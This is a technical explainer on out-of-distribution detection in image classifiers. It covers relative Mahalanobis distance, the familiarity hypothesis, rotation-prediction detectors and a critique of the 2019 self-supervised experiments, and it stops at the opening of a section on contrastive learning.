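$$\text{MD}(h) = \sum_i \frac{l_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $l_i$ is how far the input lies from the centre along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training features in that direction. For an in-distribution input, every term averages about 1, whether or not its direction helps detect outliers. 500 useless directions therefore add about 500 to the sum, and this amount varies randomly by about 32 from picture to picture.

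Suppose outliers differ from a known class in only one direction, where their centre is two standard deviations from the class's centre. A score that uses only that direction has an AUROC of 85.5%. Adding 100 directions in which outliers and ordinary inputs look the same lowers the AUROC to about 58%, and adding 500 instead lowers it to about 54%. The features still contain the useful difference, but it is small compared with the random variation in the total score.

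Ren and colleagues found this pattern in a network with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, outliers were clearly farther from the class centres than CIFAR-100 images were. In the remaining directions the distances were similar for both groups, but these directions still contributed a large part of the total distance. Detecting outliers by total distance gave an AUROC of 75.0%.

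### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the distance that has nothing to do with class. They fit one more Gaussian cloud to all the training features together, ignoring the labels, with centre $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. The *relative Mahalanobis distance* is the squared distance to the nearest class minus the squared distance to the whole data set:

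$$s_{\text{rel}}(x) = \min_c \, (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c) \;-\; (h-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (h-\mu_0)$$

where $h$ stands for the features $h(x)$.

An invented example with two features shows the effect. Two classes of equal size have their centres at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and the variance within each class is 1 in both directions. The whole data set has its centre at (0, 0). Its variance is 10 in the first direction, made up of 1 within the classes and 9 from the gap between them, and 1 in the second direction. Compare a normal input at (3, 2.5), which belongs to the first class but is unusual in the second feature, with an outlier at (1, 0), which lies between the classes:

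| Input | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared distance to whole data set | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, (3, 2.5) | 6.25 | 0.9 + 6.25 = 7.15 | −0.9 |
| Outlier, (1, 0) | 4 | 0.1 | 3.9 |

The plain distance ranks the normal input as more suspicious, while the relative distance correctly ranks the outlier higher. The second feature varies in the same way within each class as it does overall, so it adds 6.25 to both the class distance and the overall distance, and this contribution cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

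Up to a constant factor and an added constant, the relative distance is the log probability of the features under the whole-data Gaussian minus their log probability under the best-fitting class. Li and colleagues argued that detecting outliers requires an assumption about what outliers look like. Using relative Mahalanobis distance means assuming that outliers are spread out like the training data as a whole, without clustering into classes.

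Because of that assumption, the relative distance is unaffected by anything unusual in a direction that does not separate the known classes. In the example, an input at (3, 10) is ten standard deviations from anything in the training data, and its plain squared distance is 100. Its relative distance is still −0.9, the same as the normal input's.

With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the relative distance raised the AUROC of a network trained from scratch from 74.9% to 81.0%. The softmax baseline already reached 80.1%, so most of this gain only closed the gap to softmax. On a benchmark of genetic sequences, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 53.1% to 69.0%, compared with 66.5% for softmax.

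The relative distance helped more on pretrained networks that had not yet trained on the in-distribution classes. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the features of a pretrained vision transformer gave an AUROC of 67.2% with the plain distance and 79.9% with the relative distance. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 labels, the plain distance reached 94.4% and the relative distance 93.1%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that do not separate the classes, which leaves little for the subtraction to correct.

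Recent ImageNet results from Shin and Kim show a similar dependence on the network. These are AUROC figures in percent, on the OpenOOD near and far sets:

| Score | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far | Swin-T, near | Swin-T, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 55.4 | 74.1 | 79.0 | 92.7 | 75.2 | 91.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 76.7 | 86.2 | 80.0 | 92.6 | 78.2 | 92.3 |

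The relative distance greatly improves Mahalanobis detection on ResNet-50 but adds only 1 to 3 points for near outliers on the transformers. Li and colleagues also found that it made little difference for vision transformers on ImageNet-OOD and sometimes made detection worse. The relative distance did much worse than Mahalanobis distance did when they chose the directions using the outliers themselves.

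Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, report that switching from the plain to the relative distance worsened detection on a base-size DINOv2, raising the average FPR95 over five outlier sets from 33.8% to 41.4%. One possible reason is that a network trained without class labels has useful information in directions that do not separate ImageNet's classes, and the subtraction removes that information. Their experiments do not test this.

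The length of the feature vectors is another source of irrelevant variation. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traced the erratic performance of Mahalanobis distance to large differences in this length. The method uses the same Gaussian shape for every class, which describes these differences poorly. Scaling each vector to length one improved detection consistently across 44 models. On Shin and Kim's ResNet-50, the same step raises the AUROC by about 20 points for both near and far outliers.

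Janiak and colleagues generalize this scaling by dividing each feature vector by its length raised to a power $\beta$, so that 0 leaves the vector unchanged and 1 gives it length one. The best power varied widely between models and outlier sets, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. Over 21 models, the average FPR95 was 40.4% for the plain distance, 38.3% for the relative distance and 37.6% with vectors of length one. Choosing the power separately for each model, using only in-distribution data, reduced it to 37.2%. These corrections are worth making, but together they recover much less than Li and colleagues did by using the outliers to select directions.

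### Why the useful directions keep changing

A detector could keep only the useful directions if they were the same for every kind of outlier. Li and colleagues tested this on a small vision transformer. Keeping only 32 principal components, computed from ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD, improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but significantly worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs. The directions that distinguish outliers from ImageNet's pictures evidently differ between, for example, woven cloth and unfamiliar plants.

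Training the network on examples of outliers has the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" that contained cups and skyscrapers. The third class worked for bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are more similar to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

There is also no simple rule for which feature directions help detect outliers. In Ren and colleagues' CIFAR experiment, the useful directions were those with the largest variance. Using features from an ImageNet ResNet-50, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance in the Mahalanobis distance with one that treats all directions alike, which reduces the weight of the low-variance directions. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily, even though the Gaussians fit the training data less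 and less well. But Janiak and colleagues found that one vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21K labels, detected outliers best when they used mainly the low-variance directions, which held most of the signal.

Shin and Kim's score for near outliers shows that in-distribution data can identify some useful directions. They train a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rebuilds each feature vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. For each class, they take the 16 entries that are most active on its training pictures and measure Mahalanobis distance only within those directions, using that class's own covariance. Adding this score to a Mahalanobis score on ResNet-50 raised the AUROC on near outliers from 74.7% to 78.2%. With 16 random directions instead, the AUROC was 74.5%, so the gain depended on which directions were chosen. It also depended on the per-class covariance,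 since using one covariance for all classes removed nearly all of the gain.

The improvements on the two transformers in the same test were smaller, at 1.4 and 2.0 points. On the transformers, the added score was also much weaker at detecting textures than at detecting iNaturalist photographs, and adding it to the 18 existing detectors made texture detection worse about as often as better.

### The familiarity hypothesis

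The *familiarity hypothesis* holds that classifiers flag an unfamiliar object because familiar features are absent, rather than because they detect anything new in the picture.

Training gives each logit large positive weights on the features that indicate its class. An oak tree has no fur, wings or wheels, so in a CIFAR-10 classifier it would probably leave most of these features low. Every logit would then be fairly low, and a score such as energy would flag the picture. A leopard has most of the features of a cat, so its "cat" logit would be high. Its spots might be obvious to a person, but they can't lower that logit if the network has no feature for them. Classifiers therefore tend to mistake new categories for known ones that they closely resemble, and to do so with high confidence. Lang (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*.

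The hypothesis also predicts that a known object that is partly hidden should cause a false alarm, because some of its usual features are missing. A picture that shows both a known and an unknown object should go undetected, because the known object supplies all the familiar features. Consistent with this, a vision transformer accepted the picture of a flying fox in front of some oranges as an ordinary picture of oranges.

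As the hypothesis implies, Shin and Kim report that far outliers in their networks largely fail to activate the features characteristic of their predicted class, while near outliers activate them much as ordinary pictures do. This helps explain why improved scores have gained much more on far outliers than on near ones. However, the success of their added score shows that the familiar features still contain some evidence for detecting near outliers. A near outlier may activate the usual features for its predicted class in slightly unusual proportions, which a distance measured within those features can detect.

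The evidence for another prediction is mixed. If missing familiar features are the main signal, the highest logit, which weights features by their relevance to one class, should be a better score than Mahalanobis distance, which counts every feature. Shin and Kim's results on near outliers support this for ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 76.5% for the highest logit and 55.4% for Mahalanobis distance. On ViT-B/16 the order reverses, with 68.3% for the highest logit and 79.0% for Mahalanobis distance. The hypothesis seems to explain well how logit scores work, but some networks' features contain evidence about near outliers that the logits lose.

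### Is a more accurate classifier a better detector?

If near outliers go undetected because the network lacks fine-grained features, a network that classifies its known classes more accurately might also detect unknown ones better. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) made the best-known case for this. Its benchmarks split one dataset into known and unknown classes, for instance by training on six CIFAR-10 classes and using the other four as outliers. Across datasets and training methods, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

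That figure pools everything from handwritten digits to a 200-class subset of ImageNet, so part of it may only reflect that some datasets make both tasks easier. The ImageNet results avoid this problem because they all use the same known classes. Across several families of network, the correlation was 0.88 for SSB-hard, the near set, and 0.63 for SSB-easy. Within the ResNet family, it was 0.99 and 1.00. When Vaze and colleagues improved a classifier's accuracy through longer training, more varied image alterations and softer labels, its detection of unknown classes also improved. With the highest logit as its score, the improved classifier beat the best published methods of the time on four of six benchmarks.

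Vaze and colleagues' theoretical explanation is weaker than their data. A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual training loss leads to calibration when data are unlimited, so they expect more accurate classifiers to be better calibrated and therefore less confident about unknown classes. But calibration concerns only inputs from the training distribution. A classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks could be perfectly calibrated on those three classes and still call every dog a cat with 99% confidence. It seems more likely that the features a network needs for higher accuracy also happen to separate some unknown classes from the known ones.

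Janiak and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about accuracy as a guide. They compared 21 large pretrained models on ImageNet, averaging the FPR95 over two near and three far outlier sets. Two of the models are base-size vision transformers that trained first on ImageNet-21K labels and then on ImageNet-1K labels, but with different training recipes. The one known as DeiT3 is 6.5 points more accurate. The table gives their FPR95 in percent:

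| Score | ViT, 78.5% accurate | DeiT3, 85.0% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Highest logit | 40.7 | 64.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 35.7 | 37.6 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 37.6 | 36.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 47.7 | 37.0 |

The less accurate network detects outliers far better with the highest logit and far worse with nearest-neighbour distance, so we can't tell from accuracy which network is the better detector. Across all 21 models, the published figures give a correlation between accuracy and FPR95 of about −0.26 for the softmax score and −0.52 for Mahalanobis distance. A lower FPR95 is better, so more accurate models still tend to detect outliers better, but the association is loose.

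Even within a single training run, whether outlier detection improves with classification accuracy can depend on the detection score. As Ren and colleagues trained their classifier of genetic sequences, its test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. The AUROC of relative Mahalanobis distance rose along with accuracy.

The two findings are compatible because they come largely from different ranges of accuracy. Li and colleagues plotted the softmax score's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD against accuracy for 54 models. The relationship was close to a straight line up to about 75% accuracy, and above that the models scattered. All 21 of Janiak and colleagues' models are above 75%. In this range, pretraining data mattered more. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K labels had a much higher AUROC than others of almost the same accuracy. ImageNet-OOD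 takes its pictures from ImageNet-21K, so those models had already trained on the outlier classes.

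## How does predicting rotations detect outliers, and what did the 2019 experiments find?

Training a network on class labels does little to teach it what separates cats from dogs if dogs are not among the classes. Training it to predict rotations can help it learn such differences. In this task, a program rotates each training picture by a known angle, and the network predicts the angle. To do this well, the network has to learn how the objects in its training pictures are put together, and it will often do worse on other kinds of object. Its error on a new picture can therefore serve as an outlier score.

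### Training on 72 transformations

Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, applied this idea to one-class detection, where every training picture shows the same kind of thing. They altered each picture in 72 ways by combining two flip options (a horizontal flip or none), nine shifts (a quarter of the picture's size in either direction, or none, along each axis) and four rotations.

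A program applies 72 transformations to each of the 5,000 training pictures of one CIFAR-10 class, producing 360,000 pictures, and labels each with the transformation it used. A network then learns to tell the transformations apart. Nobody has to label these pictures by hand, although someone must already have gathered 5,000 pictures of one class.

To score a new picture $x$, the detector applies every transformation $T_j$ and checks the network's answers. In the simplest version, the score is the average probability that the network gives to the right answer:

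$$n(x) = \frac{1}{72} \sum_{j=1}^{72} p(j \mid T_j(x))$$

Here a high score means a normal picture. Golan and El-Yaniv's main score also allows for the network's usual mistakes. Some transformations are hard to tell apart even on the training class. For example, a nearly symmetrical object looks almost the same when flipped. For each transformation, they fitted a Dirichlet distribution to the probabilities the network gave on training pictures. They scored a new picture by how likely its 72 sets of probabilities were under those distributions. The simple average did only slightly worse.

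On CIFAR-10, the mean AUROC over the ten choices of normal class was 86.0%. The best earlier method, Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map all the training pictures close to a single point, scored 64.8%. The gap was larger on a set of cat and dog photographs, where the network trained on one animal and had to flag the other. By most standards, these outliers are near the training data. The mean AUROC was 88.8%, while no earlier method averaged above 52.5%.

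The method was weaker when the normal class was a mixture. Its mean across the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100 was 78.7%, but it scored only 58.0% on "non-insect invertebrates", whose members, such as crabs, snails and worms, have no common shape for a network to learn. A one-class support vector machine, a much older technique, reached 65.0% on that category using raw pixels, though Golan and El-Yaniv had given it an unfair advantage by using the outliers to choose its settings.

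### Scoring a picture by its rotations

The claim that self-supervised learning detects near outliers better than supervised learning comes from Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They were the first to call Golan and El-Yaniv's method self-supervised learning, and built several detectors of the same kind.

The simplest uses RotNet, an existing method for learning features without labels. The network sees each training picture at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and its softmax has four outputs, one per angle. For a test picture, the detector makes the same four copies and adds up the probabilities of the correct angles. If $R_r(x)$ is the picture turned by angle $r$, the outlier score is

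$$s_{\text{rot}}(x) = -\sum_{r \in \{0°,\, 90°,\, 180°,\, 270°\}} p_{\text{rot}}(r \mid R_r(x))$$

The score runs from −4, when the network names every rotation with certainty, up to 0.

Take a network that has trained only on horses. These invented figures are the probabilities it gives to the correct angle:

| Test picture | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | −3.84 |
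| Deer | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.87 | −3.60 |
| Ship | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.35 | −2.00 |
| Horse, photographed upside down | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.06 |

The ship is easy to flag because the network has learned nothing about masts and hulls. A threshold of −3.7 would also flag the deer, but only narrowly. A deer stands on four legs with its head at the top, much as a horse does, so what the network learned about horses mostly applies to deer too. Near outliers are therefore harder to detect with this score as well.

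### Why the task needs shape, and when it fails

Hendrycks and colleagues explain the benefit of predicting rotations with a picture of a zebra. Stripes are enough to identify a zebra, but they look much the same upside down. To tell which way up the animal is, a network has to use its shape, such as where the legs are.

The outlier experiments do not test this argument. A network could also find the top of a picture by looking for sky, which would not help it tell a horse from a deer. In the public reviews from NeurIPS, which published the paper in 2019, one reviewer who had read the reply to the reviews still found it unclear why predicting rotations should help.

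Golan and El-Yaniv have more direct evidence that the network learns the shape of its class. They trained a network on transformed pictures of the digit 3, then repeatedly adjusted the pixels in pictures of a 0 to make the score more normal. The 0s came to resemble 3s. Pictures of a 3 hardly changed under the same adjustments.

They also showed what goes wrong with symmetrical objects, using networks that only had to tell two versions of a digit apart:

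- With 8 as the normal digit and 3 as the outlier, a network that had to recognize mirror images had an AUROC of only 64.6%. A mirrored 8 still looks like an 8, so the network had almost nothing to learn from.
- With the digits swapped, the same task gave 95.7%. A mirrored 3 is easy to recognize, and the network then failed on the 8s, as a detector needs it to.
- With 8 as the normal digit again, but a sideways shift of 7 pixels in place of the mirror image, the AUROC was 91.9%.

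Rotation prediction detects outliers poorly when the *training* class looks much the same at every angle. A network trained only on oranges could do little better than assign each angle a probability of 25% for any picture, so oranges and outliers would both score about −1. Adding other transformations, such as shifts, gives the network something it can learn.

The upside-down horse in the invented example shows another weakness of the rotation score. The network recognizes the horse, but each rotation it predicts is 180 degrees away from the one the program applied. The picture therefore gets a more extreme outlier score than the ship, even though it still shows a horse. The score relies on people usually holding cameras upright, so it would be of little use for pictures with no natural top, such as those from microscopes and satellites.

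### One class from CIFAR-10

In their full one-class method, Hendrycks and colleagues combined the four rotations with vertical shifts (8 pixels up, 8 down or none) and horizontal shifts (8 pixels left, 8 right or none), making 36 versions of each picture. One network predicted the rotation, the vertical shift and the horizontal shift with three separate softmax outputs. The detector added up the probabilities of the correct answers over all 36 versions.

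The 2019 experiments compared rotation prediction with a model called "fully supervised". This model learned to tell pictures of one class from a large, varied set of other web pictures, which is a form of outlier exposure. The name is misleading because the model's only labels were "this class" and "something else", not the ten class labels. The other pictures came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was made, with the CIFAR pictures removed.

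The table gives the AUROC in percent for each choice of normal class, with the other nine classes as outliers. The last column shows results from a later attempt to reproduce the rival method, reported in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2020).

| Normal class | Rotations and shifts | "Fully supervised" rival | Both combined | Rival, as re-run in 2020 |
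|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 77.5 | 87.6 | 90.4 | 95.9 |
| Automobile | 96.9 | 93.9 | 99.3 | 98.7 |
| Bird | 87.3 | 78.6 | 93.7 | 92.3 |
| Cat | 80.9 | 79.9 | 88.1 | 88.8 |
| Deer | 92.7 | 81.7 | 97.4 | 96.6 |
| Dog | 90.2 | 85.6 | 94.3 | 94.1 |
| Frog | 90.9 | 93.3 | 97.1 | 97.8 |
| Horse | 96.5 | 87.9 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| Ship | 95.2 | 92.6 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| Truck | 93.3 | 92.1 | 98.5 | 97.5 |
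| Mean | 90.1 | 87.3 | 95.6 | 95.8 |

In the original experiment, the self-supervised method did better than the competing method on eight classes and worse on airplanes and frogs. Airplanes were by far its worst class, perhaps partly because an airplane against an even sky gives few clues about which way is up.

For the combined version, Hendrycks and colleagues trained the network to predict which transformations had been applied to normal pictures and to give all answers equal probability on the web pictures. They also rotated and shifted the web pictures so that the network could not identify them by their lack of transformations. This training raised the mean from 90.1% to 95.6%.

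Not every self-supervised task worked. Deep InfoMax, which learns features that preserve as much information about the picture as possible, had a mean of 57.9%, slightly below the 58.8% of a one-class support vector machine on raw pixels. A method that learns to cluster pictures reached 67.4%, and RotNet, which predicts only rotations, reached 83.3%. The results are therefore evidence for predicting geometric transformations rather than for self-supervised learning in general.

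Hendrycks and colleagues list Golan and El-Yaniv's 2018 method at 82.3%, below RotNet. Golan and El-Yaniv reported 86.0%, which Ruff and colleagues also use. With that figure, the improvement over the 2018 method is 4 points instead of 8.

### Thirty classes from ImageNet

CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, so Hendrycks and colleagues repeated the one-class test on 30 ImageNet classes, with 1,300 training pictures each. They trained 30 models, one per class, and tested each on the other 29 classes. The rival now learned from ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection, with the thousand standard classes removed. These are the mean AUROCs in percent:

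| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Fully supervised" rival | 56.1 |
| Rotations | 65.3 |
| Rotations and shifts | 77.9 |
| Rotations, with self-attention | 81.6 |
| Rotations and shifts, with self-attention | 84.8 |
| The same, also predicting whether the picture has been resized | 85.7 |

Adding *self-attention*, a component that lets a network compare distant parts of a picture, raised the result of rotation prediction by 16 points. Predicting shifts added less, and predicting resizing added less than one point. Switching to a different architecture, called a RevNet, raised plain rotation prediction from 65.3% to 77.5%. Much of the 30-point lead over the rival therefore depends on the choice of network, and plain rotation prediction leads by 9 points. Hendrycks and colleagues give only one figure for the rival and do not say whether it had self-attention.

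Several of the 30 classes, including manhole covers and soccer balls, look nearly the same at any angle. This may be one reason shifts helped so much.

The paper presents these one-class tests as covering near outliers, because the outliers come from the same dataset as the normal class. That removes differences in picture style, but the classes are often very different. Hendrycks and colleagues picked the 30 ImageNet classes to avoid obvious overlap, and the list includes acorn, volcano, snowmobile and grand piano. On CIFAR-10, a dog is a near outlier for cats, but a ship is not. A mean over all the pairs is therefore weak evidence of performance on near outliers, and Golan and El-Yaniv's results on cats and dogs are better evidence.

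### The rival was much stronger than it looked

An AUROC of 56.1% is barely better than chance, which is odd for a network trained on a huge set of outliers from the same source as the test pictures. When Ruff and colleagues trained this network themselves, with the same normal pictures, outliers and type of loss, its mean AUROC was 95.8% on CIFAR-10 and 97.5% on ImageNet. It outperformed rotation prediction on all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

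A bigger network does not explain the difference. On CIFAR-10, Ruff and colleagues used a simple network with three convolutional layers, and on ImageNet they used the same type of network as the original competing method.

The loss does not explain it either. Hendrycks and colleagues had called their choice of loss crucial to the rival's success. It was the *focal loss*, which reduces the weight of examples that the network already gets right:

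$$\ell = -(1-p)^{\gamma} \log p$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. With $\gamma = 2$, an example with $p = 0.9$ has a hundredth of its usual weight. Ruff and colleagues found that changing $\gamma$ made little difference. The ordinary loss, with $\gamma = 0$, did slightly better, at 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and 97.7% on ImageNet.

They were unsure why the original figures were so low, because the code for that part of the experiment was not public. They suggest that the balance of the training batches may explain this. They gave the network equal numbers of normal pictures and outliers at each step. If outliers greatly outnumber normal pictures, a network can get a low loss by calling nearly everything an outlier.

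The headline result of 2019, that a self-supervised model can surpass a "fully supervised" one, therefore does not hold for one-class detection once the supervised model is properly trained. Combining rotations with outlier exposure also becomes much less appealing, since its mean on CIFAR-10 is 95.6%, about the same as the re-run supervised model's 95.8%. The combination leads on seven of the ten classes, but by at most 1.4 points, and a poor result on airplanes cancels out these gains.

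With only 64 random pictures as outlier examples, the competing method beat the best earlier results on the ImageNet test. When automobiles were the normal class in CIFAR-10, even a network trained to tell automobiles from beavers was competitive at detecting the other classes, although the test contained no beavers.

But the training outliers have to suit the task. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022), a fuller version of the same study, used random ImageNet-22K pictures as training outliers for photographs of manufactured goods, where the task is to spot defects such as a damaged screw. The rival's AUROC was about 66%, while the best specialized methods reached about 99%, evidently because unrelated pictures do little to help a network recognize such defects.

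Rotation prediction uses no outliers, so the two methods used different information. Its score of 90.1% on CIFAR-10 is still far above the 64.8% of Deep SVDD, which also used only normal pictures for training. Ruff, Liznerski and their colleagues list the 85.7% on ImageNet as an outlier exposure result, but in the 2019 paper it comes from transformation prediction alone.

None of these comparisons tests whether class labels help a network, for example by telling it that one training picture is a frog and another a deer. One-class detection has only one known class, so neither method could learn from differences between known classes. The re-run does show that example outliers are very informative.

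### Adding rotations to a ten-class classifier

Class labels do appear in another experiment from 2019, which is closer to ordinary out-of-distribution detection. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on all ten classes and gave it a second output that had to name the rotation. Both outputs used the same features, and the training loss was the sum of the two tasks' losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{r} \log p_{\text{rot}}(r \mid R_r(x))$$

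The detector combined the classifier's confidence with the rotation loss. The baseline was a classifier trained on labels alone, and its score was the maximum softmax probability. Both methods therefore used the same class labels, and the detector added rotation prediction to supervised learning.

The table shows both measures in percent, averaged over five runs. The paper counts outliers as positives, so FPR95 is the share of ordinary pictures wrongly flagged as outliers.

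| Outlier set | FPR95, labels only | FPR95, with rotations | AUROC, labels only | AUROC, with rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 8.1 | 1.2 | 96.3 | 99.0 |
| Rademacher (two-valued) noise | 5.9 | 1.1 | 97.5 | 99.1 |
| Artificial blobs | 13.3 | 2.3 | 94.6 | 98.9 |
| Textures | 45.4 | 8.9 | 87.9 | 97.4 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 25.7 | 2.7 | 91.9 | 98.9 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 46.0 | 38.4 | 87.7 | 92.2 |
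| LSUN (scenes) | 39.5 | 28.7 | 88.5 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 45.9 | 44.9 | 87.2 | 90.9 |
| Mean | 28.7 | 16.0 | 91.4 | 96.2 |

Detection improved on all eight sets, and the mean AUROC rose from 91.4% to 96.2%. However, seven of the eight are far from CIFAR-10, and three of those are not photographs. FPR95 improved least on CIFAR-100, the one standard near set, where it fell from 45.9% to 44.9%. On house numbers, it fell from 25.7% to 2.7%.

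The AUROC for CIFAR-100 rose by 3.7 points, but FPR95 depends on the outliers that are hardest to detect. To catch 95% of outliers, the detector needs a threshold low enough to flag nearly all of the most ordinary-looking ones. These probably include pickup trucks, which have their wheels at the bottom, like the trucks in CIFAR-10. Rotation prediction seems to have improved the ranking of the easier CIFAR-100 pictures but barely improved that of the hardest ones.

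Even by AUROC, the near set, CIFAR-100, improved least relative to its room for improvement. Its shortfall from 100% shrank by about 29%, from 12.8 to 9.1 points, while the shortfall on house numbers shrank by 86%. The ten-class experiment is good evidence that rotation prediction helps detect far outliers, but weak evidence for near ones.

The source of the gain is also unclear, because the two detectors differ in both training and score. The rotation task may have given the classifier better features, or the rotation loss may be a useful second signal. Testing the softmax score on the rotation-trained network would have helped separate these explanations, but the paper reports only the combined result.

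In an earlier, smaller test of a similar idea, Golan and El-Yaniv trained one network to predict both the class and the transformation of CIFAR-10 images, then used only the transformation predictions to detect outliers. With TinyImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR-10's size as the outliers, the AUROC was 95.7%, compared with 92.1% for ODIN, a detector based on an improved softmax score. Uncertainty about the transformation can evidently reveal outliers by itself, though shrinking the images may have left traces that made them easier to detect.

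### A reversed sign in the printed score

Anyone who copies the ten-class score from the paper will get a poor detector. As printed, it is

$$\text{KL}\big[U \,\|\, p(y \mid x)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{4} \sum_{r} \log p_{\text{rot}}(r \mid R_r(x))$$

where $U$ gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. The KL divergence measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from this flat distribution:

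$$\text{KL}\big[U \,\|\, p\big] = -\log 10 - \frac{1}{10} \sum_{c=1}^{10} \log p(c \mid x)$$

The classifier part is zero for a flat prediction and grows as the classifier becomes more confident, which is a sign of a *normal* picture. The rotation part grows when the network fails to identify the rotations, which is a sign of an outlier. When the two parts are added, signs of a normal picture and signs of an outlier both raise the total.

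Suppose the classifier gives an image of a frog a 99.1% probability of being a frog and a 0.1% probability of being each other class, and the average rotation loss is 0.04. The KL divergence is 3.92, so the score as printed is 3.96. An outlier with a completely flat class prediction has a KL divergence of zero, so if its rotation loss is 0.73, its score is also 0.73, and the frog is wrongly ranked as far more anomalous. Subtracting the KL divergence instead gives −3.88 for the frog and 0.73 for the outlier, which correctly ranks the outlier as more anomalous.

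The paper calculates AUROC on the assumption that outliers get higher scores, so the minus sign is necessary. The paper's LaTeX source, which Hendrycks and colleagues also released, has the same plus sign between the two terms. The error is almost certainly only in the written formula, because reversing the class term would make the detector rank many outliers below ordinary pictures, and a mean AUROC of 96.2% would be very hard to reach.

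The formula for the one-class method has a similar error. It defines the anomaly score as the sum of the probabilities of the correct transformations, although a high sum indicates a normal image. Hendrycks and colleagues correctly negate the sum in their description of RotNet.

### What the experiments left untested

The paper's title claims an improvement in "uncertainty", but the outlier experiments measure only how well a score separates two groups of pictures. A NeurIPS reviewer noted that outlier detection and uncertainty estimation are related but not identical, and wanted experiments showing that the size of the score is meaningful to support the broader claim. A rotation score measures how unsure the network is about a picture's rotation. A network can confidently predict that a picture is upright and still be unable to tell whether it shows a cat or a dog, so the rotation score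 could be low on the pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues did not test whether the score predicts the classifier's mistakes.

The 2019 outlier-detection experiments also did not test self-supervised learning as people now usually use it, by pretraining a network without labels and then fine-tuning it for a task. In the one-class experiments, the network learned only to predict transformations, and the detector used those predictions directly. In the ten-class experiment, the network learned rotations and class labels at the same time. In the paper's other experiments, rotation prediction also made classifiers more robust to adversarial attacks, image corruptions and wrong training labels, but only the experiment on wrong labels used rotation pretraining followed by fine-tuning.

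## Do contrastive methods detect near outliers better than rotation prediction?

Without class labels, contrastive methods detect near outliers much better than rotation prediction. With labels, their advantage is small, and rotation prediction did better in a benchmark that ran the same tests on both kinds of method.

### The contrastive loss

A network can predict rotations using only features that show which way up an object is. Contrastive learning is harder because the network has to tell each training image from all the others.

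SimCLR, the version behind most of this work, takes a batch of $N$ pictures and makes two altered copies of each by random cropping, flipping and colour changes. The network computes features for all $2N$ copies, and a small extra network turns each feature vector into a shorter vector $z$. For copy $i$, whose partner from the same picture is $j$, the loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{\,\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau}}$$

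Here $\text{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The fraction is a softmax, so the network is in effect a classifier trained to pick the partner out of all the other copies in the batch.

Suppose a copy of a frog picture has a similarity of 0.9 with its partner, 0.1 with a truck and −0.2 with a ship. With $\tau = 0.5$, the partner's share of the total is 76% and the loss is 0.27. If a second frog with a similarity of 0.8 replaces the truck, the partner's share falls to 52% and the loss rises to 0.66. Training then pushes the two frogs apart, even though they belong to the same class.

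The network therefore has to keep features that distinguish one frog from another, which training on class labels does not require. Winkens and colleagues illustrate this with two-dimensional points from two classes that differ only in the first coordinate. A network trained on the labels can drop the second coordinate, and it will then miss any outlier unusual only in that coordinate. A contrastive network needs both coordinates to tell the points apart.

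The same loss also teaches the network to ignore whatever the alterations change. If the two copies of a picture often differ in colour, the network can lower its loss by ignoring colour, and may then struggle to tell a lime from a lemon. Winkens and colleagues want features that stay sensitive to camera and lighting, since unfamiliar variation in either can mark an outlier. But their alterations imitate changes in camera and lighting, so the training works against this aim.

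### Adding contrastive training to labels

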